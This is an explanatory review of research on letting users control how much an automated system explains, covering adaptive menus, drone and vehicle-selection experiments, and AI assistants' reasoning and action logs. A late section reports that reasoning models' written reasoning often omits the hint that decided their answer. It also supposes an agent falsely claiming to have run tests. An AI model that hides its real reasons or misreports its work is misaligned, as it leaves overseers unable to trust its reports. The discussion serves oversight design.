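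A calculation with invented figures shows how accuracy and predictability trade off. Suppose the drone software puts a shortcut to one picture in a side panel. Checking the panel takes the operator half a second, and finding the right picture there saves 1.5 seconds. If the operator always checks, the panel saves an average of 0.25 seconds per picture at 50% accuracy and 0.55 seconds at 70%. At 50% accuracy, an operator who always knows when the panel is right and checks it only then saves an average of 0.5 seconds. In this example, perfect predictability saves almost as much time as raising accuracy from 50% to 70%. Real users can't predict that well, which may be why the experiment found no gain in speed from predictability.

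An error in this example wastes only a glance, so the panel is worth having if it is right more than a third of the time. If the software instead replaced the picture on the main screen, saving 1.5 seconds when it chose correctly but delaying the operator by ten seconds when it didn't, it would have to be right about 87% of the time to break even. A system that is often right but hard to anticipate can therefore be useful for suggesting changes without being reliable enough to make them by itself. The toolbar experiment supports using opaque algorithms only for suggestions, and it provides little evidence about unpredictability in a cockpit, where a pilot may not discover an error in time to correct it.

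According to Findlater and Gajos, a 2008 experiment by Findlater and McGrenere found that people with very accurate adaptive menus worked efficiently but were less aware of the features they hadn't used. A follow-up found that they also did worse on new tasks. Adaptive transparency may pose a similar risk. If the drone software nearly always shows the reasons that matter for the current route, the operator may never learn about the others, such as a battery limit that will matter after the wind changes.

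### Letting the user choose when to update

A system can decide what to show while the user decides when it changes. Jameson and Schwarzkopf (2002), in *Pros and Cons of Controllability*, tested this with a conference website that recommended talks. Eighteen people, nearly all students, listed events that would suit a fictitious colleague. In one version, the recommendations changed after almost every change the user made to the list. In another, they changed only when the user clicked an "Update" button. A third version gave no recommendations. Each person used each version for seven minutes.

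People found about the same number of suitable events with all three versions. With the button, they saw 30% as many updates as with automatic updating, but 59% as many recommendations, because more new ones had built up by the time they clicked. On average, they accepted the same number of recommendations in both of these versions, and also rejected the same number. They mostly didn't respond to the extra recommendations in the automatic version, and the next update often removed them.

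Participants had no clear overall preference between recommendations that updated automatically and recommendations they requested with a button, because individuals disagreed strongly. One wrote, "I hate having the information appear automatically". Another preferred automatic updates because people who were not used to pressing the button would miss things, and a third forgot about the recommendations when he had to request them. The most successful participant wanted to switch between the two versions at will.

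Some of these differences came from personality and some from luck. The participant who did best could keep up with automatic updates partly because each one happened to add only about one new recommendation. A designer can't predict this from a user's profile, and Jameson and Schwarzkopf doubt that the designer, the user and the system could together always choose the right degree of control. They suggest that the system estimate how useful an update would be, allowing for any delay and for recommendations the user hasn't dealt with yet. The user would set how useful an update must be before it happens automatically.

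### Recommending changes, with reasons

Andrea Bunt's MICA system was meant to spare users the work of customising software while leaving the decisions to them. *Supporting Interface Customization using a Mixed-Initiative Approach* (Bunt, Conati and McGrenere, 2007) describes the system, which built on the earlier idea of a full and a personal version of Word. Users could switch between the two and choose which features to add to the personal one. When they started customising, MICA marked its recommended additions in yellow. They could add these one by one, press "Accept All", or ignore them.

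MICA chooses which features to recommend by estimating how long a user needs to find, point at and click on each one, given the user's experience. Adding a feature to the personal version saves the user from switching to the full version for it, but makes everything else in the personal version slightly harder to find. MICA recommends the feature if the time saved is greater than the delay. Suppose a user will need a feature ten times and save 3 seconds each time, while its presence slows 100 other selections by 0.1 seconds each. The saving is 30 seconds and the delay is 10, so MICA recommends it. If the user needed it only twice, the saving would be 6 seconds, and MICA would not recommend it.

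Twelve people tried Word with and without MICA's recommendations, and eight of them customised it both times. Seven of those eight preferred having the recommendations. They spent 66 seconds customising with the recommendations and 95 seconds without. They also finished the whole task about two minutes sooner with the recommendations, although the difference in task time was only marginally significant (p = 0.063). People made 96% of the additions that MICA recommended. Without recommendations, they added only 78% of the features it would have suggested.

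The experiment shows how such a system could perform with very good information. MICA could not yet infer what users knew or which features they would need, so the researchers supplied this from questionnaires and the task instructions. A version that had to guess would make worse recommendations, and users might not notice, since they accepted 96% of the recommendations in the experiment.

One participant who used "Accept All" could not remember what she had added and reopened the customisation screen seven more times to check. Although she had approved every change, she knew little more about the result than if the system had made the changes itself.

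MICA could also explain why it recommended a feature and how it had worked this out, but nobody in the experiment opened the explanation. Most said they were too focused on the task or didn't need it. The training hadn't covered it, so they also didn't know what it contained. In Bunt's doctoral thesis, *Mixed-Initiative Support for Customizing Graphical User Interfaces* (2007), participants in a second study were asked to read the explanations beforehand. Most then wanted them available, for reasons such as trust and being able to predict the recommendations, but some did not. The fact that people don't open an explanation is therefore poor evidence that they have no use for it. The same problem affects designs that reveal explanations in layers.

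### Automatic model selection in ChatGPT

A much larger group of users faced the same question in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users had previously picked a model from a menu, but now ChatGPT selected one for each task by default. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can enable a setting to continue accessing legacy models* noted that this might help beginners but seem less transparent to advanced users.

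Some users could still choose a model themselves at launch, though reports differ about which users. The Decoder reported that a setting brought back older models such as o3 and GPT-4o, and that only Pro subscribers could select GPT-5's "Thinking" version themselves. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*, subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan were not supposed to keep the older models.

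After complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then announced that users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5. He expected most people to want Auto. The system still chooses unless the user does, so the arrangement is closer to a combination of automatic and manual selection, although The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* called it a shift away from automatic selection.

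This was not an experiment. BGR reports that people also complained about GPT-5's personality, performance and usage limits, which all changed at the same time as the method of selection. Some users may have wanted GPT-4o back because they liked its replies, not because they objected to automatic selection. The 2002 study of Word had the same confound on a far smaller scale. Altman's remark about Auto was a prediction, and people may stay with a default without preferring it.

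The restored choices did not give users control over which models stayed available. An entry for 28 May in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announces the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. Paid users could still use some older models then, until OpenAI withdrew those too. The company began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July, and its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list another new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. Any choice users have in late 2026 is among different models from the ones they argued about the year before.

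## How do progressive disclosure and on-demand explanation put transparency under user control?

Users can control an explanation by choosing when it appears and how much of it they see. With progressive disclosure, the system shows a short explanation first and lets the user open more detail in layers. With on-demand explanation, it explains nothing until the user asks. The alternative is system-set transparency, where the software or its designer decides how much to explain.

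*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) tested software that automatically adjusts how much information it shows. Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen with help from a robot. Before each building, the robot recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. The simplest display gave only the robot's finding and recommendation. A fuller one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected, and the fullest also included seven thermal images from inside the building. The software estimated each participant's trust from whether they followed the recommendations, and their workload from how quickly they decided. It then chose a display for the next building that would balance accuracy against speed. In tests with 197 people, accuracy and speed with the adaptive software both fell between those with the simplest and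 fullest displays. People decided most accurately when they always had the thermal images, but they also took longer.

Several objections to adaptive automation also apply here. The display changes without the user requesting it, sometimes from one building to the next. Akash and colleagues fitted their model to missions in which the display stayed the same, so the model doesn't account for any effect these changes have on people.

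The estimate of trust may also be wrong. In the model, a trusting person agrees with the robot about 98% of the time and a distrusting person disagrees more than 99% of the time, so "trust" is little more than a record of whether the person agreed. The software could not distinguish someone who studied the thermal images and agreed for good reasons from someone who followed the robot blindly.

People also may not notice that detail is missing. They probably would in this task, because seven absent images leave an obvious gap, but an operator would have no such clue if a drone display omitted one reason out of five.

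The objections about handovers don't apply, because participants always chose the armour themselves. They never had to take over a half-finished job or work out who was doing it. A badly timed change to the display will usually do less immediate harm than a badly timed handover, though a missing image could still lead someone to choose the wrong armour.

The designers also had to decide how to weigh correct decisions against quick ones. The software never showed the thermal images when the two had equal weight. When correct decisions had 95% of the weight, it showed the images to people it estimated were very trusting. A person controlling the display could make this choice separately for each building.

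### From a summary to the details

Suppose the drone software moves drone four from the eastern slope to the stream. A display under the operator's control could then work as follows:

1. The screen shows a default summary: "Drone four moving to the stream, 12 minutes, moderate confidence."
2. The operator opens the first layer and reads the main reason, which is that lost hikers often follow water. A second layer holds the battery figures and the other routes the software considered.
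3. The operator asks a question that the layers don't answer, such as "Why not the gully?" The software replies that searching the gully would take 15 minutes and the battery will last only 12.
4. The operator sets a standing preference. From now on, the screen will always show reasons for route changes near the gully, and never for small corrections in the wind.

The layers in progressive disclosure depend on the designer's guess about what the operator will want first, while on-demand explanation lets the operator ask directly about whatever seems odd. A standing preference saves the operator from repeating the same question, but it can become outdated when the search moves elsewhere.

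Designers layered interfaces long before they used the technique to explain AI. UX Tigers, the website of the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, traces the approach to John Carroll's "training wheels" software, which blocked functions that beginners didn't need. People using the ordinary version spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the training version made impossible. Apple's interface guidelines had a section on progressive disclosure by 1992.

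Nielsen, in an essay also called *Progressive Disclosure*, warns that hiding the wrong things is worse than hiding nothing. If a designer hides a feature that people use every day, those people lose time on every visit. He recommends using data on how often people use each feature to decide what to hide. This works for menus, but frequency is a poor guide for explanations. The drone operator may need to know about a battery limit only once a month, but on that day it may be the most important fact on the screen. A better rule would show a reason first when it is unusual or could change the operator's decision.

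"Why not" questions are useful when the software leaves out something the operator expected. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Air Force system for dealing with hostile drones. The system ranks the possible responses but doesn't show operators why a response is unavailable. It can also act by itself under some conditions, which confuses operators who don't know those conditions.

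Barber and colleagues plan to let operators raise or lower the amount of detail, using the three levels of the SAT model. The first level would show which responses the rules currently prohibit, the second which rule prohibits each one, and the third how these prohibitions are predicted to change as the hostile drone moves.

Operators could make this choice during training, in the briefing, during the mission and in the review afterwards. The stages before and after the mission matter because an operator has little attention to spare for explanations during it and may not remember them. The drone operator might learn in the briefing that the software favours water, then need only a few words about it during the search. The paper describes a design and a planned experiment, so it has no evidence yet that operators choose well.

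### What people ask, and when

In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied users' demand for explanations. Context-aware applications use sensors to act without explicit commands, so users often can't tell what triggered an action. In one experiment, people read scenarios about four such applications and said what they would want to know. In a second, participants chose among types of information and judged whether the answers satisfied them. The information people wanted depended on the situation, and they wanted more of it when the stakes were higher.

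That year, Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami also tested whether the answers help. More than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of explanation and then answered questions about how it worked. Explaining why the system had done something improved understanding and trust. Explaining why it had not done something else led to less understanding, but people still performed adequately. A "why not" answer may cover only the one alternative the person asked about, which could be all the drone operator needs during a search.

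People's views on detail can change once they have used it. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) tested a program called the E-meter, which rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by adding up the weights of words from a list of 600. Its ratings differ from people's own by about 16 points out of 100 on average. One version showed only a meter for the whole text. The other also coloured each word to show how it affected the rating.

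The analysis covered 74 people, after the researchers excluded 26 because of their answers to open questions. Before using the program, people predicted that the version with coloured words would be slightly more accurate. After writing at least 100 words with each version, they split evenly, 37 to 37, over which version they would use again. Thirteen mentioned that the colours were distracting, and one of them would have minded less if the colours could be turned off. Yet people rated their workload about the same with both versions on a standard questionnaire.

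Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the meter alone thought it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same calculation, which ignored context. With less detail on the screen, these people overestimated what the program could do. Others preferred the plain meter after the colours revealed the program's mistakes. One had written about feeling "isolated" and saw the program mark the word as unimportant.

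In a second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students. Half saw the coloured words as they wrote, and half saw them only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted colours only on the most emotional words. Some were puzzled that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of first-person pronouns to low mood. Four thought the colours contradicted the meter, because most words were green while the overall rating was low. One of them eventually worked out that a single strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mild ones.

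This study shows how people make sense of detail, but it offers little evidence on whether they would ask for it, because pressing the button was part of the procedure. The results also don't compare the two groups' understanding. In a longer 2020 article, Springer and Whittaker report that people were more likely to consult the details, and gained more insight from them, while they were learning how the system worked. This suggests that experienced users will ask less often. That is sensible as long as the system stays the same, but someone who learned last month how the drone software behaves may not think to ask again after an update.

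Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with simple feedback, partly because it hides possible errors while people form a rough idea of the system. That may be reasonable for a program that rates diary entries, but it could be dangerous in a drone display, where the operator needs to find the errors. A safer summary would leave out the routine steps and keep the signs of trouble.

A more recent experiment, described in *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), found that presenting details in stages can help people criticise a system. In the experiment, 32 people read about the training data for a tool that recommends property, then wrote a critique of the tool. They saw either a summary or a detailed account, shown all at once or in stages. The detailed account shown in stages led to the best critiques, with a mental load similar to that of the summaries. The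 same detail shown all at once didn't consistently lead to better critiques than a summary. People nevertheless preferred the summaries.

The study had only about eight people in each group, so it is weak evidence about the size of the benefit. Participants also had nothing else to do, and their task made further detail worth reading. The people who tried the MICA system were busy editing documents, and none of them opened its explanations. Layers probably work better for someone reviewing a system than for someone using it to get another job done.

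### When is it worth asking?

An operator who asks for an explanation spends time on it, so asking pays only if

(chance the advice is wrong) × (chance the explanation reveals the error) × (loss avoided) > cost of reading.

Suppose 20% of the software's route recommendations are wrong, an explanation reveals half of the errors, and a bad route wastes ten minutes. Reading takes half a minute. Asking then saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 minute on average, twice what it costs. An operator who believes that only 4% of the recommendations are wrong will expect to save 0.04 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.2 minutes, and won't ask. The operator's arithmetic is fine, but the first number is wrong. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

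This kind of mistake is hard to correct because people who trust the software too much are the least likely to read the explanations that would change their minds. For this reason, Barber and colleagues warn that giving people control over transparency could make miscalibrated trust worse. Someone who trusts the software too little will read explanations they don't need, but will see evidence that the software is usually right.

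The same asymmetry is the strongest argument for system-set transparency. When Akash and colleagues gave correct decisions most of the weight, their software showed the thermal images to people who seemed to trust the robot very much, and who were the least likely to request them.

Operators don't have to treat every recommendation alike, though. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations and 20 are wrong. Its summary marks 25 recommendations as uncertain, including 15 of the wrong ones. The other five errors are among the 75 recommendations it doesn't mark.

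| What the operator reads | Time saved | Time spent reading | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| All 100 | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Only the 25 marked uncertain | 75 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 62.5 minutes |

Reading explanations selectively is best here, even though the operator misses some errors that the unread explanations would have revealed. The operator can do this only because the default summary includes an accurate measure of confidence. If the software marked every recommendation as certain, the operator would have to read every explanation or none.

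The formula also leaves out the possibility that an explanation leads someone to reject good advice. The students who objected to the rating of "I" were disagreeing with a part of the E-meter that was probably right. Suppose an explanation makes the drone operator reject 10% of the correct recommendations, and each mistake also wastes ten minutes. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 minutes. Asking then saves only 0.2 minutes before subtracting the time spent reading, so it is no longer worthwhile, even for an operator who knows the true error rate.

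The dispute over who should control transparency therefore depends largely on whether the software or the operator can better estimate these quantities. The software may have records of how often it has been wrong in similar conditions. The operator is more likely to know how serious an error would be, for instance because the hiker has diabetes and no insulin. The operator also knows what else needs attention at that moment, and so what reading an explanation would delay. Neither can predict whether a particular explanation will reveal an error.

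This division of knowledge suggests a combined design. The software could flag recommendations that are uncertain or very important, and the operator could decide which ones to open. To counter excessive trust, the software could also occasionally show a full, unrequested explanation at a quiet time. The operator would then see some evidence of the true error rate without first suspecting a problem.

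### Agreeing in advance on what to report

Whenever an operator requests an explanation or the automation offers one unprompted, someone must judge whether it is worth the interruption. Miller's *Delegation and transparency* proposes that operators decide, when they delegate a task, what the automation will report. This lets them make much of that judgement beforehand.

An instruction establishes what the supervisor expects to happen, so later reports can focus on whether it is happening. Miller gives the example of an anaesthetist who supervises several subordinates, reviewing the initial plans and then getting periodic updates. Subordinates may interrupt other work only for a significant departure from the plan.

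The drone operator could make a similar agreement when calling the "Search area" play. The software might show the plan before launch, confirm when the drones have covered half the slope, and interrupt only if they can no longer finish. The plan in the earlier example had two minutes of search time to spare, so the software sends an alert if a headwind takes up three minutes in total, but not if it takes up only one.

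Because the reports were agreed in advance, that silence should mean that the search is going to plan. If the software chose when to hide its reasons, silence could also mean that it had classed the operator as too busy to be told. Even with agreed reports, silence could mean that the software has crashed, so the routine confirmation at the halfway point is still useful.

A clear instruction also helps the operator ask better questions when something goes wrong. Miller points out that a supervisor can then find out whether the subordinate missed the instruction, understood it differently or couldn't carry it out. If drone two flies over the western slope, for example, the operator can ask whether the software has the wrong boundary. Without an agreed boundary, the operator would first have to work out whether the drone was in the wrong place.

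Reports agreed on in advance do little to reveal a bad plan. If the hiker is not on the eastern slope, the drones can search all of it on schedule without triggering an alert, so the operator needs to be able to ask why the software rates the slope as worth searching. The software also won't report a surprise that nobody thought to include, such as a second set of footprints leading away from the stream. Miller's proposal is a good way to reduce routine questions, but operators still need on-demand explanations for other questions.

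### Reasoning and action logs in AI assistants

AI assistants now use progressive disclosure for the model's reasoning, which is the text it generates before its answer, and for the log of an agent's actions, such as opening files and running commands. Many products collapse one or both by default to a short line that the user can open for more.

Anthropic's Claude Code shows how much a default can matter. In early 2026, the company changed the display to show only how many files the agent had read, and users had to expand the line to see the file names. The Register reported in February that developers objected. Some wanted the names in view so that they could stop the agent early if it was looking in the wrong place. Anthropic defended the simpler display but changed the "verbose" setting so that users could see the file names again without all the other detail.

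The objection makes sense under the formula for asking. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent is reading the wrong file, a glance at the name would reveal the error half the time, and each error wastes ten minutes. The expected saving from a glance is 0.05 minutes, or 3 seconds. That is worth a one-second glance, but not the five seconds it might take to stop, expand the line and find the right place again. Hiding the names therefore removed a check that was worthwhile only because it was so quick. The changed setting worked as a standing preference, so people who wanted the names had to ask only once. Complaints like these don't show how many users preferred the shorter display, since people who are content with a change seldom write about it.

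Users who open a layer see only what the system supplies. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. Such a summary may leave out something in the raw reasoning, which may itself not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so current rates may be quite different. But the experiment shows that a user could open every layer of an explanation and still not find what decided the answer.

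An unfaithful explanation is less likely to reveal an error, which lowers the second number in the formula. If explanations reveal only 10% of errors instead of half, asking in the route example saves an average of 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2 minutes, less than the half minute spent reading. A fluent but incomplete explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Miller wrote in 2014 that machines, "to date at least", never tried to mislead a supervisor about whether they were following instructions. A supervisor of AI agents can't safely assume this, and an explanation can mislead without any intent to deceive.

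Action logs can be more dependable than the model's reasoning if the program that runs the agent's commands records them, because the model then has no part in writing the log. A user can compare the log with the model's account. If the agent claims to have run all the tests but the log contains no such command, the user has found an error that further explanation from the model might not have revealed.

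## Does choosing the transparency level improve people's decisions?

Letting people choose how much explanation they see has not made their decisions more accurate in the few experiments that have tested it directly. But in one experiment, people who could choose decided faster and trusted the system more. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and knew of only one earlier experiment, in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020).

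### Why asking might help

People often accept automated advice without checking it, even when the evidence against it is on the screen. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online study of decision support in which many participants spent little time on the explanations. So a designer who adds explanations to the drone display can't assume the operator will read them.

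Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to make better use of an explanation they had asked for. They drew on theories of attention in which people look at information more often, and process it more deeply, when they expect it to be valuable. Someone who asks for an explanation presumably expects it to be valuable, so they should compare it carefully with the rest of the screen and catch more of the system's errors.

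This argument has a gap. People who expect an explanation to be valuable may both ask for it and read it carefully, even if asking doesn't change how they read. Suppose the drone operator cares about the reasons for a route near the gully but not for one over open ground. If the screen always shows both sets of reasons, the operator can study those for the gully route and ignore the others, just as they would if they had a button to show reasons on request. Choice improves decisions only if asking makes people read more carefully than they otherwise would, or if hiding unwanted detail leaves them more attention for the rest.

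People may also read less carefully when they already have an answer. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), participants chose vehicles for missions, sometimes with a recommendation and sometimes without. Recommendations made them faster and more accurate, but worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. They seemed to scrutinise extra information more when they had no recommendation, yet the extra information significantly improved their choices only when they had one. An operator who presses a button for more detail still sees the recommendation, and so may read the detail less carefully.

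### Agreeing more often without judging better

An explanation can make people agree with a system more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Researchers separate the two with four measures from signal detection theory:

- **Hit rate** is the share of correct recommendations that the person accepts.
- **Correct rejection rate** is the share of wrong recommendations that the person rejects.
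- **Sensitivity, or d′,** is how well the person tells correct recommendations from wrong ones. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where the false alarm rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts.
- **Response bias, or c,** is the person's general tendency to agree or disagree. It equals −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and a negative value means a tendency to agree.

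The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and about −0.25 for 40%.

Suppose the drone software recommends 100 routes, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. Three operators respond as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Operator | Good routes accepted | Bad routes rejected | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
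|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 48 of 80 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 66 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Agreeable | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Discerning | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 90 | 2.56 | 0 |

The agreeable operator makes 18 more correct decisions than the sceptical one but is no better at telling good routes from bad. Agreeing produces more correct decisions because the software is usually right. Even someone who accepted every route without looking would make 80 correct decisions. But the agreeable operator accepts eight bad routes, compared with two for the sceptical operator. If accepting a bad route can lead to the loss of a drone and rejecting a good one wastes only a minute, the sceptical operator may be preferable.

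An explanation that made a sceptical operator more willing to accept the automation's advice would raise the hit rate and the total score, but it would raise d′ only if it also made the operator better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a 2026 experiment, found that people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully change. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming.

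### Requested explanations against a fixed sequence

Vered and colleagues compared two ways of getting an explanation from an intelligent agent in a simulation with several vehicles. People either requested the information they wanted ("demand-driven" transparency) or had to step through the explanation in a fixed order ("sequential" transparency).

A workshop paper by the same researchers, in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), describes the method in more detail. Participants used uncrewed vehicles to watch over sites at sea and on land. The agent recommended two plans, and the participant had to pick the better one or reject both. Tabs on the screen contained the agent's inputs, inferences and predictions, much like the three SAT levels.

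According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants with demand-driven transparency chose high transparency on 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the agent more than participants with the fixed sequence did, and were about as accurate.

Among the 36 students in the workshop paper, those who could request information took about 15% less time (p = 0.04) and rated their trust at 4.04, against 3.66 with the fixed sequence (p = 0.01). They chose correctly 55% of the time, against 51%, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Accuracy varied so much between people (standard deviations of 27 and 21 points) that the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction.

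The workshop paper also makes two claims that its figures don't support. It describes the system as much easier to use with requests, but the usability ratings did not differ significantly (2.23 and 2.13, p = 0.25). It says requests reduced workload, but the only related result it reports is the shorter response time.

The main limitation is that the fixed sequence made people go through information they might not have wanted. If stepping through the whole explanation took 30 seconds (an invented figure), people who opened it on only 68% of trials would save an average of 0.32 × 30 = 9.6 seconds per trial, even if they read no more efficiently. Higher trust could also partly reflect relief at not having to click through every step.

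Comparing user-chosen transparency with a display that shows everything at once would be a harder test, because people can skip parts of such a display by looking elsewhere. The experiment is decent evidence that designers shouldn't force people through an explanation, but it provides little evidence on whether asking for information improves judgement.

### Choosing a vehicle with an imperfect adviser

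Tatasciore and colleagues made this harder comparison. On each mission, students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. They considered how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could detect it. Each factor had a percentage weight, and conditions such as rain along a vehicle's route could change its scores.

An automated adviser called the Recommender labelled one vehicle Plan A, and participants either accepted it or chose Plan B. The Recommender was right on 80% of missions. The researchers told participants that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and gave them feedback after every mission.

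With low transparency, participants saw how heavily the Recommender weighted travel time, fuel and detection. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each factor, and bar charts of the scores with the conditions it had taken into account. Low transparency corresponds roughly to SAT Level 1, and high transparency to all three levels.

A simplified mission shows how the charts could help or mislead. Suppose fuel has a weight of 80%, so it decides the mission. Vehicle 1 needs 30 units and vehicle 2 needs 40, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds another 20. Vehicle 2 is the right choice, at 40 units against 50. If the Recommender overlooks the rain, it recommends vehicle 1 and draws its bar at 30 units, with a green outline and no rain symbol. (The numbers are invented.)

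A participant who compares the chart with the map will notice that the rain is missing, but the chart alone shows a shorter bar with a green outline, which makes the wrong advice look well supported. If people process information more carefully when they request it, they should catch more of these errors.

Some correct recommendations also contained a mistake too small to change the answer, so participants couldn't succeed by rejecting the advice whenever they spotted one.

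In the first experiment, 73 students completed 50 missions with fixed low transparency and 50 with fixed high transparency, mixed at random. They chose the level themselves on another 50. Before each mission, they saw the weights and conditions for six seconds, without the advice, and rated how difficult the mission seemed. On "high risk" missions, a mistake would cost them more of a bonus worth up to 30 Australian dollars.

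The second experiment had 88 new students and a separate block of 50 missions for each arrangement. It dropped the preview, the difficulty ratings and the risk levels. When participants had a choice, each mission started with low transparency, and they could press a button at any time to add the remaining information.

### Who asked, and when

Participants chose high transparency on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though the extra information appeared without delay and didn't noticeably clutter the screen. The researchers had designed it that way because people in a pilot study were more reluctant to choose high transparency than expected.

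Individual students varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment, 12 of the 73 students never chose high transparency and 4 always did. In the second, 21 of the 88 never chose it and 12 always did. For students who never pressed the button, adaptable transparency was in effect fixed low transparency.

People chose high transparency more often when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, the missions on which they chose it had an average difficulty rating of 5.54 out of 10, compared with 3.86 for the others. In the second, 63% of those who had ever chosen it said they based the choice on difficulty.

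Risk had no significant effect on how often participants chose high transparency. They chose it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, although a larger potential loss should make an explanation more worth reading. These participants knew the stakes but barely acted on them, which weakens the argument that users should control transparency because they know the stakes.

Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that the bonus was too small to matter, because an earlier study with the same kind of bonus found that people checked advice more, and rejected more of the wrong advice, when the risk was high.

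### Results for accuracy, workload and trust

Choice didn't improve sensitivity in either experiment. In this table, "choice" means that participants set the level themselves.

| Measure | First experiment (73 students) | Second experiment (88 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Fixed high 92%, choice 91%, fixed low 88% | Higher with fixed high and with choice than with fixed low |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant difference | No significant difference |
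| Sensitivity (d′) | No significant difference | No significant difference overall |
| Response bias (c) | Fixed high −0.48, choice −0.42, fixed low −0.30 | No significant difference |
| Decision time | No significant difference | Faster with fixed high than with fixed low; choice not significantly different from either |
| Workload | Higher with choice than in the fixed block | No significant difference |
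| Trust | No significant difference between choice and the fixed block | Higher with choice than with fixed low |

In the first experiment, people accepted more correct advice when they could choose the transparency level than when it was fixed at low. But they also became more inclined to agree in general, which seems to explain the result better than improved judgment does. Careful reading should also have led them to reject more wrong advice, and there was no sign of that. Correct rejections were most common with fixed low transparency, though the differences were not significant.

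The higher workload in the first experiment probably came from making the decision rather than operating the control, because participants also had to confirm the assigned level before each mission in the fixed block. The block with choice was also only half as long. In the second experiment, participants rated their workload after every mission, which should be more precise than a rating at the end of a block, and the difference was not significant. Any extra workload from choosing is therefore likely to be small.

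In the second experiment, trust was higher when people could choose the transparency level than when it was fixed at low (p = 0.03). The evidence that trust was also higher with fixed high transparency than with fixed low was almost as strong (p = 0.051), and choice and fixed high did not differ significantly. Seeing more information, at least some of the time, could explain both increases, so the result doesn't show that people value having a choice.

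Choice also has an arithmetical disadvantage when the measure is accuracy. Suppose that always showing the full explanation prevents five errors in 100 missions. People who open it on only 41 of those missions have to prevent five errors in 41 to do equally well, or about 12 per 100 explanations opened. They could manage this if they opened the explanation on exactly the missions where it helps. Otherwise, each explanation they opened would have to do them more than twice as much good. (The five errors are invented.)

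If people were equally accurate when they chose the transparency level, they would have done so while reading less. That would help a drone operator with other work to do, but these students had only one task at a time, so they had no other use for the attention they saved.

### How strong is the null result?

Choosing to see more information can improve decisions only if the information helps, and in these experiments it did not reliably do so. In the first experiment, sensitivity was no better with fixed high transparency than with fixed low transparency. In the second, the overall comparison of the three arrangements fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

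Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that randomly mixing low and high transparency in the first experiment stopped people from developing a steady way of using the charts. Their second experiment gives some support to the idea that people need practice. Sensitivity didn't differ between arrangements in the first block, but in the last block it was better for people with fixed high transparency than for those with fixed low (d = 0.60), while people with a choice didn't differ significantly from either group.

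If practice matters, choice could slow learning, because someone who rarely opens the charts gets little practice reading them. The students may also have needed more time before they could choose well, since they were novices and were still improving when the experiment ended. Experts might open explanations more selectively or know which part to check.

The experiments could also have missed a modest benefit of choice. The researchers aimed for a sample large enough to detect a difference between fixed high and fixed low transparency as large as the one they had found before (d = 0.43). With these samples, a benefit half that size would reach significance only about half the time. The correct rejection rate is especially imprecise, because each participant gets only ten chances to reject bad advice when the adviser is wrong on 20% of 50 missions.

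It might seem simpler to ask whether people decided better on the missions where they chose high transparency. But they chose it on missions they found harder, so a comparison would confuse the effect of the explanation with the effect of the mission. Suppose people are right on 65% of hard missions without the charts and 75% with them, and on 90% of easy missions either way. If they open the charts only on hard missions, they will be right 75% of the time with the charts and 90% without, so the charts will look harmful even though they help. (These numbers are invented too.)

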